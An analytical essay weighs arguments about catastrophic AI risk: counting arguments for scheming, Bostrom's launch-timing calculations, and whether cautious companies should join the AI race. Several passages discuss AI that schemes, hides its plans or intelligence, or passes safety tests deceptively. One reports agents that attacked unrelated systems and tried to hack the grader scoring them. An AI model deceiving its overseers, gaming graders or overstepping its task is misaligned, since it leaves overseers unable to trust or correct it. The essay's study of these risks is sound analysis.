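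Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can greatly outperform people at some of the skills a takeover would need. They predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think both involve so much chance that the best people are already near the limit. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at human ability, because forecasting has improved repeatedly since the 1980s as researchers found better forecasters and better ways to combine their judgements. Another critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, says some of these predictions have already proved false or soon will. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately offered predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology.

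For dangers that remain, they favour audits, monitoring and the ordinary security practice of giving each system no more access than it needs. The AI Futures Project agrees that these measures would help with systems of roughly human ability. It says espionage is a better comparison for defending against a much more capable adversary. An intelligence agency with secure computers still has to worry about whether its staff are working for the other side.

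Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and decline to attach probabilities, so someone could accept their median and still think there was a 20% chance of catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out, just as further measurements settled whether an asteroid with a 2% chance of hitting Earth was on course. The AI Futures Project replies that people could have said the same about a COVID pandemic in early March 2020. The normal-technology view is therefore a reason to doubt that catastrophe is the default, but a poor basis for thinking the launch risk is negligible.

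### What training selects

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the right values are a narrow target. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize a closely related argument by the researcher Joe Carlsmith about scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned so that it can pursue other goals later. According to this argument, a schemer could have almost any goal and still behave well in training, whereas an honest system needs fairly specific goals. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

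Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning makes a false prediction in another case. Researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Each remaining pair has 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training examples perfectly is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. Almost all of these functions get nearly every new sum wrong. If training picked one at random, the network would almost certainly fail to learn addition, but it did well on sums that weren't in its training data.

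Networks can represent functions that fit the training examples but fail on new ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These networks lay close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training doesn't find the bad ones because it is strongly biased towards some solutions over others, so we can't infer much about which solution it will reach by counting them.

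A May 2026 essay, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, makes the point with an old puzzle. A circle passes through all three corners of an equilateral triangle, and someone draws a random line across the circle. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If you join two random points on the circle, the chance is 1/3.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, the chance is 1/2.
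- If you pick a random point inside the circle as the line's midpoint, the chance is 1/4.

The question has no correct answer until somebody specifies how to choose the line. Likewise, we can't infer much from the proportion of possible goals that are dangerous without an account of how training leads to particular goals.

Several pessimists made a good reply in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and others would weight each goal by how readily training reaches it. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, so this kind of counting correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. It doesn't predict that an AI will learn the goal its developers intended, because that goal may not be the simplest. A competent schemer would also pass new tests, whereas a network that hadn't learned addition would fail on new sums.

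An experiment by Langosco and colleagues gives some support to both sides. They trained a system to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right instead. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of training games, the system learned to go after it, even though stranger goals would also have fitted those games. But the researchers knew what to vary, and could see at once when the system had gone wrong.

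Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection to the counting argument removes one reason to expect schemers, but it can't by itself justify so low a number. They also give some positive reasons to doubt that schemers will emerge. For instance, they argue that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically on a subtle cue. One commenter answered that anyone asking about powerful AGI has already assumed a system capable of long-term planning and effective deception. The 2026 essay is more cautious than either side and questions any confident prediction of what future AI will want.

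### Amodei's objection and Häggström's reply

Amodei instead disputes the argument from instrumental convergence. In the version he describes, developers train a model on many tasks, such as writing apps and designing drugs. Gaining power helps with many of these tasks, so the model learns to seek power in general, and eventually does so in the real world at people's expense. He says this reasoning "mistakes a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He adds that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often a neat story about its behaviour turns out to be wrong.

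Häggström calls this a mixture of "it's complicated" and an appeal to authority. He writes that if work in the laboratory has taught Amodei that the dire predictions will fail in ways that benefit humanity, "he owes it to us to concretely lay out the object-level reasoning". Häggström also objects that Amodei makes pessimists sound more certain than they are by writing that they think disaster will come "inevitably".

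The complaint is fair to the passage Häggström quotes, but Amodei's next paragraph gives a concrete reason to doubt the prediction. The prediction assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal and works out everything else as a means to it. Amodei says Anthropic's researchers have found that a model instead picks up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing it first learns from. Later training mostly selects among these and does little to create new goals. It can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model has less to work out from the goal alone.

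That argument is about how present models work, but Häggström asked about superintelligence. Amodei himself notes that models become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks, which brings them closer to what the theory assumes. Humanlike motives would not guarantee safety either, since plenty of people have misused power. Amodei's examples of what might go wrong include a model that learns from science fiction to rebel, one that decides humanity deserves extermination for how it treats animals, and one that concludes it is in a video game and must defeat all the other players.

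Amodei and the pessimists disagree less than his tone suggests. He rejects the argument from first principles that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, but he still calls it "a real risk with a measurable probability". He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, which is compatible with a fairly gloomy view of what happens if they don't.

### Fixing faults while systems are weak

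Cars and planes became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and improved the next version. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that AI can become safer in the same way. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They reject Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers get only one try, because they see no reason to expect a sharp boundary between AI too weak to resist control and AI strong enough to kill everyone. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, and developers to learn from what happens during it.

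Barnett and colleagues say this is already happening. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI's models became much better at following instructions, without anyone finding a grand solution to alignment. OpenAI released them, saw problems and patched them. Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison between training and evolution. Evolution can shape a brain only through a small set of genes and can't change what the animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison, since a child raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

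Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy with dragons to argue that gradual progress would make little difference. If people raised dragons to be slaves, how quickly the dragons grew up would hardly matter, because once mature "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows anything about raising dragons, whereas developers have years of experience with AI.

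This argument depends on whether dangerous faults would show during the intermediate stage. Flattery and cheating on tasks do show, so developers can work on them. An AI planning a treacherous turn would hide its plan, and its good behaviour while it waited would look just like successful correction. But a system that its developers intend to replace next year has less reason to wait. If its successor will have different goals, a takeover attempt with poor odds may be its only chance, and a failed attempt would be the kind of warning Barnett and colleagues expect. The warning might never come if successive systems shared the same goals. Developers might also miss it. Amodei has said that everyone in Washington would know if a "country of geniuses" existed in a data centre, but Häggström objects that a misaligned superintelligence might hide how intelligent it was.

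Cappelen and colleagues are pessimistic about oversight for two other reasons. First, every safeguard has some weak point, such as a tired operator or a faulty off switch, and small risks add up. A 0.1% chance of disaster each year comes to about 5% over 50 years, but 63% over 1,000. Second, success encourages developers to build something more powerful, which the old safeguards may not contain. The argument from accumulated risk depends heavily on the long time frame. The problem of outgrown safeguards applies just as well to the next decade, and it is more serious for anyone who expects correction to keep pace with AI development.

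### When delay costs more lives than it saves

If the risk is small, the benefits become an argument against caution. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would do little to make it safer, since technologies become safer through use. During the delay, people would die who could have been saved by better medicine. He thinks a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would not.

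A rough count supports both judgements. About 170,000 people die each day, a figure Bostrom also uses, which comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. If a one-year delay cuts the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, it saves 830 million people on average, while 62 million die during the wait. If a ten-year delay cuts the risk by one point, it saves 83 million on average, while 620 million die. Barnett puts the deaths from a ten-year delay at nearly a billion, which is too high at present death rates, but the conclusion is the same with the smaller figure.

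How low must the risk be before delay does more harm than good? Let R be the launch risk now, d the share of people who die during the wait, and r the fraction by which the wait reduces the risk. Suppose, generously to Barnett, that a successful launch saves everyone still alive. Launching now saves a share 1 − R of people on average. Waiting saves (1 − d)(1 − R(1 − r)). With d at 0.75%, a year's wait saves more lives only if it reduces the risk by at least this much:

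| Launch risk now | Reduction needed from one year of waiting |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% of the risk |
| 20% | 3% of the risk |
| 5% | 14% of the risk |
| 1% | 75% of the risk |
| 0.5% | Impossible: removing all of it would not be enough |

Barnett's inference from low risk alone therefore holds only if the launch risk is below about 0.75% for a one-year delay, or about 7.5% for a ten-year delay. Above those levels, his argument also depends on his claim that waiting does little to improve safety. At a launch risk of 5%, for example, a one-year delay would be worth the resulting deaths if it removed a fifth of the danger, but not if it removed only a tenth.

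These thresholds are calculated only for people now alive, on the assumption that AI would end deaths from every cause as soon as it arrived. If a year's delay caused a tenth as many deaths, the one-year threshold would fall to 0.075%. Barnett's argument is hard to combine with Narayanan and Kapoor's, because if AI takes decades to change medicine, a short delay causes far fewer deaths than Barnett supposes. Barnett stresses that AI powerful enough to exterminate humanity could also cure ageing. His case depends on AI being that powerful, so he has to rely on alignment or oversight to keep people safe and cannot also count on a technical plateau.

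## The case that people now alive should accept a high risk

Barnett's case for speed holds only if the launch risk is low or safety research achieves little. Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, defends a fairly early launch even when the risk is high. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", though more slowly, since on the present course nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century.

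### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. He thinks this comparison is better than the one some writers make to Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, facing a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill the patient at once or give them many healthy years. A high chance of dying during surgery does not settle whether to operate. The decision also depends on how good life would be afterwards and whether a better surgeon will be available next year.

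A failed launch would kill everyone, whereas a patient who dies in surgery leaves everyone else alive. The comparison with surgery therefore works best for someone who considers only the people now alive. Bostrom takes this person-affecting view in the paper and defers the impersonal view, which also counts possible future generations, to other work. He also excludes what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

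Bostrom does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct. After posting the paper on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long argued about AI risk, he told critics there that he would not endorse the view all things considered. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view.

### Launch now or never

The simplest model compares an immediate launch with no launch. Its figure of 40 remaining years without superintelligence is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom derives the 1,400 years after a successful launch from the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. About 0.07% of them die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If that rate never rose with age, people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400, though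 a tenth would die within about 150 years and half within about 970.

If the launch risk is x, launching gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years. That is more than the 40 they would expect without it if the chance of success is above 40/1,400, or 2.9%, so launching raises life expectancy at any risk below about 97%. If success brings only 60 years, the chance of success must be above 40/60, so the risk must be below 33%. If life after the launch is also better, so that each year is worth two of today's, these limits on the risk rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

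Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. When commenters called the number arbitrary, he agreed that it somewhat was, and said he chose it to illustrate that life expectancy rises even at quite high levels of risk. Using 14,000 years instead would raise the limit only from 97.1% to 99.7%. Whether success would end ageing, and for whom, matters far more. One commenter suggested that only billionaires might get the longer lives. If one survivor in a hundred got 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the average would be about 54 years and the limit would fall to 25%.

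The model also has only two outcomes, a much longer life or immediate death. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept a chance of misalignment even higher than 97%. Another commenter pointed to possibilities worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Those would lower the acceptable chance.

### When to launch

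People could also launch later, after more safety research. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m1 the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Let P be the launch risk at a given moment. Bostrom assumes that P falls by the same fraction, g, every year. The continuous rate of safety progress, r, is then −ln(1 − g), so progress of 10% a year makes r about 0.105.

Should people launch now or wait a little longer? Per year of waiting, the average person still alive faces three effects:

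- The launch becomes safer. The risk falls by rP, which is worth 1,400 × rP years.
- People live through the wait itself, which adds one year.
- A share m0 of people die and miss a launch that would have given them 1,400 × (1 − P) years on average, at a cost of 1,400 × m0 × (1 − P) years.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the two gains exceed the loss. Dividing everything by 1,400 gives rP + m1 > m0(1 − P), which rearranges to P > (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). People should therefore launch once the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), or immediately if it is already lower.

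Suppose the risk from launching AGI starts at 50% and falls each year by 10% of its current level. At first, waiting a year adds about 75 years to the average person's life expectancy by making the launch safer, and subtracts 17.5 because they might die before it, so waiting is clearly better. As the launch gets safer, each further year removes less risk, and those who die during the wait miss a better prospect. The gain and the loss are equal, at about 28.5 years each, when the risk reaches 18.6%, which takes 9.4 years.

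The waits in the next table are Bostrom's, and the other figures follow from his formulas.

| Yearly safety progress | Launch once the risk is at or below | Wait, starting from 50% | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 700 |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 910 |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 1,231 |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1,330 |

Slow and fast safety progress both favor a short wait before launch. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, people die during the wait and the survivors face nearly the same risk, so they may as well launch now. If it removes half the risk each year, waiting is worthwhile, but a much safer launch is possible soon. From a starting risk of 50%, waiting is pointless if progress is below about 2.3% a year. The longest worthwhile wait, about 9.6 years, comes when progress is just under 8% a year.

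Very long waits require a very high starting risk as well as slow progress. With a starting risk of 99% and progress of 0.1% a year, the best wait is 58 years. (For a risk of 95% and progress of 1%, the published table gives 14.3 years, but a commenter noticed that the formula gives 31.4.) Someone who puts the risk at 5% and progress at 10% a year should launch immediately.

The same commenter worried that anyone who repeated the calculation each year would get the same wait each time and never launch. That would not happen while safety was improving. After one year at 10% progress, the risk would have fallen from 50% to 45%, and the remaining wait from 9.4 years to 8.4.

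### What lengthens or shortens the wait

The basic model values a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom then adds three complications in turn, and the table shows how each changes the best length of time to wait when the starting risk is 50%.

| Model | Progress of 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
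| Also, life after success is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Also, people are averse to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting means caring less about a benefit because it comes later. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the ordinary 40 are worth about 18. Success then makes life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable. The highest risk at which an immediate launch beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%, so the 97% figure depends heavily on giving full weight to years many centuries away.

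Better lives after a launch shorten the best wait, but only up to a point. With 3% discounting and safety progress of 10% a year, someone who faced a 50% risk should still wait about three and a half years even if life afterwards were infinitely good. When life after launch would be good enough, the best date is the one that maximises a person's chance of living to enjoy it, and some waiting raises that chance by making the launch safer. Better lives can also reverse the effect of discounting. Discounting favours a later launch for someone who expects only a longer life, because most of the extra years are far off, but an earlier launch for someone who expects a much better life, because an impatient person wants the improvement to start soon.

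Risk aversion here means valuing each further year of life less than the one before. Bostrom points out that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once. He uses estimates from health economics in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. Doubling a lifespan then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, which doesn't justify the coin flip, but multiplying it by about 2.6 would. A person with 40 years left would therefore accept an even chance of dying immediately or living just over 100 more years. Anyone who would refuse that bet is more cautious than these estimates imply. The economist Charles Jones, whose growth model Bostrom cites, found that his own answer was highly sensitive to how quickly extra benefits lose their value.

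Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the results, which is true if safety research is fast. With safety progress of 50% a year, the best launch dates under all four versions of the model fall within about eight months of each other, but at 1% a year they range from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years.

People also have conflicting interests, which averages do not show. Those who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch, and the old and sick may not live to see a safer one. Many theories of social policy give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, a position that philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch than the models above do. He adds that the younger populations of poor countries do not fully make up for their shorter life expectancy.

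The argument could support the opposite conclusion if the young count as worse off because they have had less life. Bostrom tests this idea on a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die of a disease at 30 without treatment. There is only one dose of a medicine that would let the recipient live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less so far, since both would otherwise die at the same age.

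Bostrom responds at greater length to the view that people need about 70 years of life and gain little from more. On that view, a launch could deprive the young of years they need and would offer the old little, so people should wait much longer. He replies that extra years look unappealing now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, though it gives little indication of whether they would want another thousand years.

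### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom next drops two assumptions used in the models so far, that people could launch AGI today and that safety improves at a steady rate. His new model has two phases. In the first, AGI does not yet exist, so researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. The second begins when developers have a system they could deploy, which they can then examine directly, test under controlled conditions and use to help with safety research.

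Bostrom expects safety to improve very quickly at the start of the second phase, then more slowly as researchers use up the easier ideas. In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. Pausing for the first 1.3 years of this phase would cut the risk by almost half. At 5% a year, one of his rates for the first phase, the same improvement would take more than 12 years.

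A short pause just before deployment is therefore worth far more than an equally long delay now. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and the risk that launching it would kill everyone is 50% today and falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives. Using the model with discounting, better lives and risk aversion, Bostrom finds that the best pause is 1.3 years. Launching after that pause still carries about a 20% risk of killing everyone.

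If people could also shorten the first phase, in this scenario they should skip it and launch 1.3 years from now. They would get the benefits five years sooner, but the risk would rise by six percentage points to about 26%. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning move quickly to AGI, then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully. One commenter compared this to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last possible second.

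Bostrom assumes the scenario rates and gives no measurements to support them. If researchers learned little from the finished system, they would have much less reason to hurry to build it. The strategy also requires somebody who is able to pause. Bostrom says a leading developer could use its lead over rivals to take extra precautions, but he estimates present leads at a few months, while the best pause in his scenarios is often more than a year.

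He also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The initial risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, and developers run a test each time they have reduced it by a fifth. A system with an 80% risk fails a test 80% of the time. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. With AGI five years away and slow progress until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk from 20% to 17%. But these tests are informative only because dangerous systems tend to fail them. A system planning a treacherous turn would try to pass, and developers who followed this policy might launch it sooner than they would have without tests.

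Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and he lists many ways an attempted pause could backfire. He is less guarded in one version of the paper, where he writes that it "becomes clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the LessWrong version, this only "becomes plausible". The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit predicted in the comments that people would cite the paper as general support for acceleration anyway, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

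### Too many early deaths

The models probably overestimate the harm of a short wait. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 200 million deaths a year at the world's present population, but the real number is about 62 million, or 0.75%. A constant rate can match the real average of 40 remaining years, but because most people die old, it puts far too many of the deaths in the first few years, which are the ones that matter for a short delay.

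With a death rate of 0.75%, a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best time to launch under the timing rule is when the risk has fallen to 6% instead of 18.6%, which means waiting about 20 years instead of 9.4. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, so the true figure would be somewhat less than 20 years, but still well above Bostrom's.

The difference is greatest for the young. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the model assumes after a successful launch, so m0 equals m1. Under the rule, that person should keep waiting as long as safety is improving, however small the risk has become, until age begins to raise their death rate. Bostrom accepts that the young and healthy can wait longer, but his main tables do not show how much longer.

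Other dangers would make waiting riskier again. Bostrom expects that systems just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, and a major war or pandemic could kill many of the people a delay was meant to protect. Someone who thought such dangers added 1.75 percentage points to the yearly death rate would be back at the paper's rate of 2.5%.

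### Killing 97% of people for certain

In expected years of life, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, provided that survivors get 1,400 years each. In both cases, a person who does not know whether they will survive can expect 3% of 1,400 years, or 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise have. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that the launch risk could represent the expected share of the population that dies.

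A LessWrong commenter used this to argue against the gamble. Almost everyone would find it abhorrent to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. But anyone who cares even slightly about what happens afterwards should consider the gamble worse, because the 3% who survived the killing could have children and rebuild. So anyone who rejects the killing should reject the gamble too.

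Bostrom answered that he had never meant to show that a 97% risk was acceptable. The simple model shows only that building AGI raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97%, and it leaves out risk aversion and fairness between people. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random group of people differently from allowing technological progress to continue. Killing 97% of people would also leave most people dead and the survivors with enormously long lives, and many people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

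The commenter replied that the problem also affects the models that choose a launch date. In the basic timing model, with a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, people launch when the risk has fallen to 32%, which gives an average of 774 years of life. Killing 32% of humanity to give everyone else centuries of life would still be an atrocity.

Bostrom is right that deliberate killing seems worse than taking a risk, but we can change the example so that nobody intends to kill. Suppose a treatment spreads through the air, gives 3% of people 1,400 years of life and kills the other 97% as a side effect. Releasing it would still be monstrous, and a company that launches superintelligence is also acting, not merely letting progress continue. The main remaining difference between the two cases is inequality. It would be odd if the treatment became acceptable when altered so that,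 97% of the time, it killed the survivors as well.

The example shows that a rise in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a high risk, as Bostrom accepts. A defender of such a risk also needs a principle about when it is permissible to gamble with other people's lives. But the objection does not prove that every risky launch is wrong. Most people accept a new vaccine that may save millions of lives and kill a few, and a launch risk of one in a million would be more like that.

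### Longer lives without superintelligence

The surgery comparison assumes there is no other treatment. Another commenter complained that Bostrom modelled safety progress in great detail, with eight scenarios and several discount rates, but never estimated the chance that ordinary biotechnology would greatly extend life within the next 20 to 40 years.

That chance matters a great deal in the simple model. Suppose people now alive have a probability p of getting their 1,400 years without superintelligence. Never launching is then worth 1,400p + 40(1 − p) years, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 97% × (1 − p). The limit is 78% if p is 20%, and 49% if p is 50%. These figures assume that the treatments would arrive in time for everyone, so a breakthrough in 30 years would lower the limit by less.

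Bostrom does consider what would happen if such treatments appeared. If AGI were five years away and the risk today were 50%, a fall in the death rate to 1 in 1,400 when AGI arrived would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a starting risk of 95%, the best pause would lengthen from 5 years to nearly 14, or to 29 if people discounted the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%.

If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to put off the launch for 50 years, since most of them could expect to live to see the launch. He gives no probability for any of this, so his main results apply to a world in which no such breakthrough is in sight.

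Bostrom told the commenters that progress on longevity had been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason to pause late rather than early. Some commenters also asked about freezing people after death. He thought there was a reasonable chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, but doubted many would sign up, because hardly anyone has. He added that if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.

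### More than years of life

Kulveit's main objection was that the models count the length and quality of people's lives and ignore most of what they want. People also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they can understand. A real patient considers everything they care about when deciding whether to have surgery. In Kulveit's view, Bostrom replaces that patient with a planner who considers only the length and quality of life.

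Bostrom replied that he was analysing the consequences of a choice, whoever ought to make it, just as a doctor might set out the trade-offs for a patient. He added that grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, and he thinks the two might roughly cancel out. As for understanding the world, superintelligence might explain it better than anyone can now.

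His answer about the end of the world is less satisfactory. He said that the wish to prevent it belonged in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside. But many people now alive have that wish, so an analysis limited to their interests could still include it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that considering existing people is not the same as assuming that they do not care about the future of humanity. Others in the discussion doubted that people care much about that future, since people have fewer children than before and governments spend mainly on the living.

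Even a modest concern for later generations would lead people to wait much longer. One commenter used Bostrom's basic model to work out how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. With a launch risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, people who care only about their own lifespans do best to launch after eight months and can expect 1,120 years of life. People willing to give up the tenth would wait 11 years and could still expect about 1,008. The longer wait would cut the chance of killing everyone from about 19% to 6%.

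## Why developers who fear the technology build it

Bostrom's models are about when humanity should launch superintelligence, as if someone could decide for everyone. No company can. If one developer stays out, people get whatever its rivals build. This helps to explain why people who think AI could kill everyone work at the companies building it. They usually give some mixture of three arguments:

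- The benefits are worth the risk.
- Others will build it anyway, so a company should consider only the difference its own work makes.
- The risk is not fixed, and careful builders lower it.

The benefits are a reason for somebody to build superintelligence, but not for any particular company to do it. The claim that others will build it anyway would equally justify building a technology with no benefits, such as a new nerve gas, so long as the company's version was a little less deadly than the others. The claim that it is better for careful developers to build it could justify a company joining a race it wishes had never started.

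### Amodei's essays of 2026

Amodei uses all three arguments. He began his career as a biologist, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within a decade. He says the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed anyone could build AI safely. Unlike Bostrom, he does not argue that benefits on this scale would justify a high risk, so his case from the benefits depends on his case for careful builders.

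In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei relied heavily on the claim that others would build powerful AI anyway. He called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company refused to build it, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw room only for a "slight moderation" in the pace of development, in which the democracies could deny autocracies the chips they need and use the resulting lead of a few years to build more carefully. He wanted regulation to stay limited until there was stronger evidence of imminent danger.

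By June, Amodei thought the evidence existed, at least for cyberattacks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed requiring AI models to pass safety tests, as aircraft must, and letting governments block the release of models that fail.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader scoring them. The incident caused little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could take over the entire internet.

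He also thought there was now something useful to do with extra time. He had seen little point in the pause proposed in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models are a far better subject. This weakens one of Anthropic's original reasons for building AI, that nobody could study the worst dangers without systems near human level. Such systems now exist, so the company needs a different reason to build stronger ones quickly, unless the worst dangers will appear only in those stronger systems.

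In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei writes that the risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He still considers stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

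So Amodei still held the premise that others will build the technology. In January he concluded from it that slowing down substantially was hopeless, but by September he had concluded that companies in democratic countries should slow down together, with help from their governments, and that those governments should then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman's position has shifted in a similar way. In 2015 he was almost certain that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. On the day Part 2 appeared, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become and called for shared safety standards, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). A limit on everyone's AI makes sense only if somebody can enforce it on the other developers.

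### When joining the race lowers the risk

How much safer than its rivals must a company be before joining the race does any good? Suppose that if it stays out, its rivals will launch a superintelligence that has a 40% chance of killing everyone. If it joins, it has a 25% chance of launching first. But another competitor also speeds up the race and leaves less time for safety research, so the chance that a rival's superintelligence would kill everyone rises to 45%.

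If the company joins, the total risk is a quarter of its own launch risk plus three quarters of 45%. That is below 40% only if its own launch risk is below 25%. A company somewhat safer than its rivals, with a launch risk of 35%, would raise the total from 40% to 42.5%.

More generally, suppose the rivals' launch risk is R if the company stays out and R + d if it joins, and the company's chance of launching first is q. Joining lowers the total risk only if the company's own launch risk is below R − d(1 − q)/q. The table gives this limit when R is 40%.

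| Company's chance of launching first | Rivals' risk does not change | Rises by 2 points | Rises by 5 points | Rises by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 22% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 25% | 40% | 34% | 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 38% | 35% | 30% |

If safety progress is 10% a year, one of the rates in Bostrom's models, launching a year early raises a 40% risk to about 44%, and launching two years early raises it to about 49%. The last two columns therefore correspond roughly to speeding up the race by one and two years. A company with little chance of winning affects the outcome mainly by making the others hurry. If it has a 10% chance of launching first and raises its rivals' risk by five percentage points, it increases the overall risk even if its own AI is perfectly safe.

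A company that joins for this reason therefore also has a reason to try to lead. Amodei acknowledges the problem that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

The case for joining looks much stronger if rivals copy the company's safety methods. Suppose copying cuts the rivals' risk by eight percentage points, while a faster race adds five. Their risk then falls from 40% to 37%. If the company has a 25% chance of launching first, joining lowers the total risk as long as the company's own risk is below 49%, so it could be more reckless than its rivals and still do some good.

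Amodei calls this effect the "Race to the Top" and says it was part of the reason for founding Anthropic. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is decent evidence that companies will copy practices that help them hire, but weaker evidence that they will copy one that delays them by months.

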